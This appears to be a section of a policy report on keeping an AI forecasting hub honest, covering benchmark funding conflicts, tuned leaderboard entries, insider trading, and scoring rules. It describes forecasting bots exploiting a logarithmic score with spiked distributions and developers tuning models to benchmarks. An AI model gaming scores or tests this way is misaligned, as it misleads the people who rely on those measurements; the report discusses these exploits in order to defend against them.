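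Panel members should get a flat fee for each complete set of forecasts they submit on time. A single large prize for the most accurate forecaster would attract attention, but it would also encourage gambling. With 50 equally good forecasters, an honest one has about a 2% chance of winning. If she puts nearly all her probability on an extreme result that she thinks has a 5% chance, and nobody else does the same, she wins whenever it happens. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning to about 5%, even though it makes her forecast much worse. If the hub also wants to reward accuracy, it should pay a small bonus that rises steadily with each forecaster's own score over a year or more.

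## How could an AI forecast hub be kept honest?

Unlike a virus, an AI company can respond to a forecast. It can train its models for a particular test, fund the test, or delay a model's release by a week, and any of these could decide whether a forecast turns out right. Forecasters also have reasons to cheat, since a good record brings money and attention. A hub can prevent much of this with rules published before its first round, although some of these rules depend on people declaring their interests honestly.

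### When a company pays for the test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a test OpenAI had paid for. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admits that it should have done so more systematically.

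Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But OpenAI had only promised verbally not to, according to an Epoch AI comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could not yet use them to check o3's score.

Keeping the solutions to 50 problems secret is a good remedy, but a set that small can reveal only a large difference in scores. If a model scores about 25%, a gap of up to 13 percentage points between those 50 problems and the other 250 could easily be chance. OpenAI would also receive the text of the 50 problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

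A hub should ask each supplier of target data who paid for the test, who owns the questions and who can see the answers. It should publish the replies before it adopts the target, and refuse any test whose funding a company can keep secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Disclosure lets the hub choose a different target, though it doesn't stop a company from training on the answers.

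### A leaderboard entry tuned to win

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had customised to appeal to voters. The public could download only a different version, and Neowin reports that the unmodified model ranked below rivals that were months old.

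The site's organisers published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed their policies. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the model was customised. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. A forecast of Llama 4's rank could have been right for one version and badly wrong for the other.

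*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested at least 27 private variants before the release. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. To see how much luck could add, the researchers entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 20 points from luck. It could gain more by entering versions that differed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulations, and several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta. But their test with identical models is simple enough for others to repeat.

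A hub's first remedy is to count only models that the public can use and scores that someone other than the developer has measured. A company could still train its public model for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. An index of many tests, such as the ECI, is harder to inflate this way.

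Release dates are harder to protect from manipulation. Suppose the record ECI is 172 and a company has a model ready that would score 180. Delaying the release from June 30 to July 1 would change the June outcome from 180 to 172. The hub could ask for forecasts of the record on several dates, so that a short delay would affect only one outcome, but it can't do much about a company that holds a model back for months.

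### Should AI company employees take part?

OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The report also describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. The timing doesn't prove that the traders were insiders, but forecast questions about AI companies give insiders an opportunity to use confidential information.

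In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud over bets on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. It is the largest alleged insider trading case at an AI company, though it didn't involve AI models. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) puts his profit at $1.2 million. One winning bet was on a singer whose market odds had been close to zero. His lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Google said he had found the information with a tool available to all its employees, so a hub shouldn't assume that only a few senior people know a company's secrets.

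The prediction market Kalshi excluded a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast after finding that he had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators (Fortune (2026)).

Letting insiders take part could also improve a hub's forecasts, since someone who knows a release date can correct a forecast that everyone else has wrong. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how prediction markets have courted insiders, arguing that their bets provide a useful signal. People who bet against insiders in a market lose money, whereas the other teams in a hub would only look less skilled than they are. That matters less, but it would still mislead anyone who used the scores to choose forecasters.

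Insiders could also mislead on purpose. A company that opposed a new law might encourage its staff to forecast few incidents while Congress was debating it, because a poor forecasting score would hurt the company far less than the law would.

The hub should accept forecasts from AI companies' employees who have their employer's written permission, but publish those forecasts as a separate group and leave them out of the ensemble and the bonuses. Other teams could then use the companies' forecasts in the next round, and after a few years the scores would show how much the companies had known.

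This relies on people saying where they work, so it would miss an employee's friend, an investor or a contractor who kept quiet. Kalshi could look for suspicious winnings, but a hub with about 24 outcomes a year would struggle to tell inside information from a lucky run. The hub could at least suspend for two years anyone who had lied about their employer, as Kalshi did with the editor.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

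A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to get a good average score, but honesty isn't always the best way to come first. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening. Nine report 70%, and the tenth can report whatever she likes. Only the forecaster with the lowest Brier score wins the prize, and the organisers draw lots if there is a tie.

| Her forecast | Her expected Brier score | Her chance of winning |
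|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2100 | 10% |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.3000 | 70% |

If she reports one percentage point above her honest view, she beats everyone whenever the event happens. If her rivals work this out, they will report 72% or 75%, and she will have to go higher. Only a forecast of 100% can't be beaten when the event happens, so the contest pushes people towards a forecast none of them believes.

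A steadily rising bonus avoids this problem, but first place on a public leaderboard also brings publicity, which the hub can't divide among forecasters. The hub can make first place less important by showing which differences are too small to matter. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. A leaderboard could list such a group alphabetically as "top ten".

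Forecasters can also improve their average by answering only the questions they find easy. One bot in that tournament had an average good enough for the top five but answered only 51 of the 297 questions. It came 41st because Metaculus ranks bots by total score. A hub could instead fill every missing forecast with the baseline. A team could still rely on the baseline when it had no better idea, but it couldn't raise its average by skipping quarters when the baseline did badly.

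### Spikes that exploit the score

Some bot makers found a way to score better on Metaculus without knowing more about the outcome. Some questions had whole-number answers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but accepted forecasts on a continuous scale. The bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which produced a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution".

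This works because a logarithmic score, like the one in Metaculus's head-to-head comparison, depends on how densely the forecaster has concentrated probability around the outcome. Suppose an ordinary forecaster gives 60 aircraft a 5% chance and spreads it evenly from 59.5 to 60.5, while a bot puts the same 5% between 59.9 and 60.1, where it is five times as dense. If Airbus delivers 60 aircraft, the bot scores 100 × ln 5, or about 161, more points than the ordinary forecaster. People had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen, so they couldn't do the same.

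Metaculus fixed the questions it found by converting them to a type that allows only whole numbers. A hub that scored 23 quantiles with WIS would mostly avoid the problem, because WIS depends on how far the quantiles are from the outcome. The risk would return if the hub used a logarithmic score for severe incidents. In that case, the hub should ask for the probability of each count, such as zero, one or two, and pay a small reward to anyone who reports a new loophole before using it.

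### Copied forecasts

A forecaster can get a respectable score by copying someone else. ForecastBench includes the current market price in many of its questions, and Good Judgment points out that one model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with those prices. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On the benchmark's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

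Copying can mislead readers even when the copied forecast is good. Suppose 20 of a hub's 30 human forecasters repeat last month's median, and the other ten raise their forecasts because a new model has just come out. The median will stay the same, and readers will think that 30 people considered the evidence and saw no reason to change.

Keeping submissions private until the deadline prevents copying within a round. To discourage copying from earlier rounds, the hub could adopt Dominus's suggestion and mark on its leaderboard the score a team would get by copying, in this case by resubmitting last month's ensemble. A team that stayed below this line for a year would be adding nothing. But the hub can't prove that a particular team copied, because two careful forecasters may reach the same number independently, as Dominus also points out about the ForecastBench entries.

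### One operator, many bots

An operator who enters enough bots can guarantee that one of them looks skilled. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers, so an operator could enter 64 bots and assign each a different combination, with every forecast at 0% or 100%. One bot would get a perfect Brier score whatever happened, and the operator could advertise it as the best AI forecaster in the world.

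The hub should therefore rank only one entry per operator, and the operator must name that entry before the round. The hub can publish the other entries unranked, for research. The AI stream would merge entries that share a language model. This protects the ensemble but not the leaderboard, because an operator could build its bots on different language models.

The main weakness of this rule is that one person could use false identities to register as five hobbyists. Hobbyists have built some of the best bots, so the hub shouldn't make entry difficult for them. It could ask for proof of identity only from people who want a bonus or a place on the leaderboard. It could also compare all the bots' errors each quarter and question the owners of any bots whose errors are almost identical.

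### How later data leak into old forecasts

Developers will want to show that their methods work on past data, but those data may include corrections that forecasters didn't have at the time. Suppose a state first reported 60 hospital admissions for a week and later corrected the number to 100. A team forecasting at the time started from 60 and predicted 65 for the next week. A researcher testing the same method a year later starts from 100 and predicts 105. If the true number for that next week was 110, the live forecast missed by 45 and the later one by 5.

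This explains most of the 11% advantage that Google's researchers reported for their ERA system over the CDC hub's ensemble. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the hub ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
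| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

In the nine cases with the largest corrections, Google's average WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. One date during the Christmas holidays, when reporting is unreliable, accounted for 28% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk think the researchers, who knew they were using later data, underestimated how much it mattered.

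An AI hub would have the same problem with incident counts, because editors add many incidents months late. Testing a model on today's database gives it information that nobody had at the time. The hub should keep a dated copy of its target data for every round and require retrospective tests to use those copies.

Dated copies don't help when a language model's training data may include the outcomes, or when a developer tries 50 methods on old data and reports only the best. The leaderboard should therefore count only forecasts that the hub received before the outcome. This rule should apply to statistical teams as well as AI systems. A new team can use retrospective tests to improve its method while it builds a record.

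### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath also shows how a sensible correction can cause a dispute. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Scores rose for all models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set.

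Suppose a hub had asked in April whether any model would score at least 85% by June 30. If a third of the answers in the old key were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%. So the answer would be "no" on the old version and "yes" on the new one, and forecasters on each side could reasonably argue that they were right.

The question should name the version of the test. If the supplier later finds errors but keeps the old version available, as Epoch AI did, the hub should score forecasts against the named version and publish the corrected result alongside the original result. Officials would see the better measurement, and no forecaster would lose because of a change made after the deadline. If the old version disappears, the hub should cancel the question.

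Epoch AI's early notice was good practice because it gave every forecaster the same warning before any corrected scores existed. A hub should ask its suppliers to promise the same kind of notice. Otherwise, a supplier's staff and their friends could be the only people who know that a score is about to jump.

Even experienced organisers have to annul questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament, or 9%. At that rate, a hub with 24 outcomes a year would lose about two. But annulment also gives teams a way to avoid bad scores, so a team that gave 95% to the wrong answer has a strong incentive to argue that the question was ambiguous.

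The hub could limit this by accepting complaints about wording only between publishing the questions and the forecasting deadline. After that, the outside panel would hear only appeals about misread data, misapplied rules or events the rules didn't cover. For each annulled question, the hub should publish the scores every team would have received under each reading, so that anyone can check whether the panel's decisions keep helping the same people.

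### Forecasts that change the outcome

A useful forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a serious AI incident next year has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it tightens security rules. The government has promised to tighten them if the forecast is above 20%.

| Published forecast | What the government does | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Tightens the rules | 10% |
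| 10% | Nothing | 30% |

No single forecast would be right, because any forecast above 20% would lower the chance to 10%, and any forecast of 20% or less would leave it at 30%. The hub would look inaccurate because the government had used its forecast as intended.

The remedy is to publish two forecasts, 30% without the new rules and 10% with them. The government needs both numbers anyway to decide whether the rules are worth adopting. But if the government always acts, nobody can check the 30% forecast against what happens without the rules. Forecasters could exaggerate that number without penalty, which is one more reason to ask several independent groups for it.

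If the hub wants to excuse misses caused by a policy response, as Australia's COVID-19 forecasters did, it should list which policies count before the round opens. Otherwise, forecasters could blame almost any miss on somebody's reaction.

Forecasts can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues write that some models of AI progress increasingly shape investment. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades investors to pay for more data centres, progress may speed up. A small hub would probably influence investors much less than AI companies' own announcements do. Comparisons between teams would stay fair because all teams are scored against the same outcome, but the hub's forecasts as a whole might look more accurate than they would have if nobody had read them.

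### Publishing failures

Chatbot Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 names, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without notice to their developers. They recommend that the site publish a full list of removals and never let a company retract a score.

A forecast hub should keep every score public under the name the team used at the time, including the scores of teams that drop out or that the hub suspends. If teams could delete their records when they left, the remaining records would make the hub's forecasters look more accurate than they were.

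An outsider should also write a yearly report on the hub's failures. It should describe the ensemble's largest error on each target, any annulled questions, and any decision that a user based on a forecast that proved wrong. The CDC evaluates its own seasonal outlook and graded the RSV result generously, which shows why someone outside the hub should do the evaluation.

### When to withdraw a forecast

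The CDC kept publishing COVID-19 case forecasts for more than a year after their prediction intervals first failed badly. An AI hub should decide in advance when it will stop publishing a set of forecasts, and it should test separately whether their intervals are reliable and whether they beat a baseline. The COVID-19 case forecasts beat their baseline on average, so a rule based only on the baseline would not have stopped their publication.

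The first test is for overconfidence. The table shows how often two possible rules would suspend a forecast, if misses are independent.

| Rule for suspending a forecast | If intervals contain 95% of outcomes | If they contain only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two misses in the last four outcomes | 1.4% | 69% |
| Three misses in the last eight outcomes | 0.6% | 86% |

For a quarterly target, the first rule is better because it needs only a year of data, while the second could need two. The hub should count one forecast per outcome, such as the one made three months ahead, because a single surprise could make twelve monthly forecasts of the same number all miss. Real misses will also tend to come in runs, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than in the table.

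The second test is whether the ensemble does at least as well as the baseline. If its total WIS over the last eight outcomes is higher (worse) than the baseline's, the hub should withdraw it as an official forecast and publish the baseline instead. Eight outcomes are too few to prove that the ensemble is worse, but the hub doesn't need proof, because officials have no reason to prefer a complicated forecast that has done no better than a straight line.

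After a suspension or withdrawal, teams should keep submitting forecasts and the hub should keep scoring them in public. The ensemble could return once it has beaten the baseline over four new outcomes with no more than one miss.

The rules for suspending a forecast should apply automatically. If the board could withdraw a forecast whenever it had doubts, a government or donor could press it to remove one that was merely alarming. The drawback is that automatic rules are most likely to suspend a forecast just after AI has made an unexpected jump, when officials most want one. The hub should then show officials each team's forecast alongside its recent errors, and say plainly that there is no official forecast.
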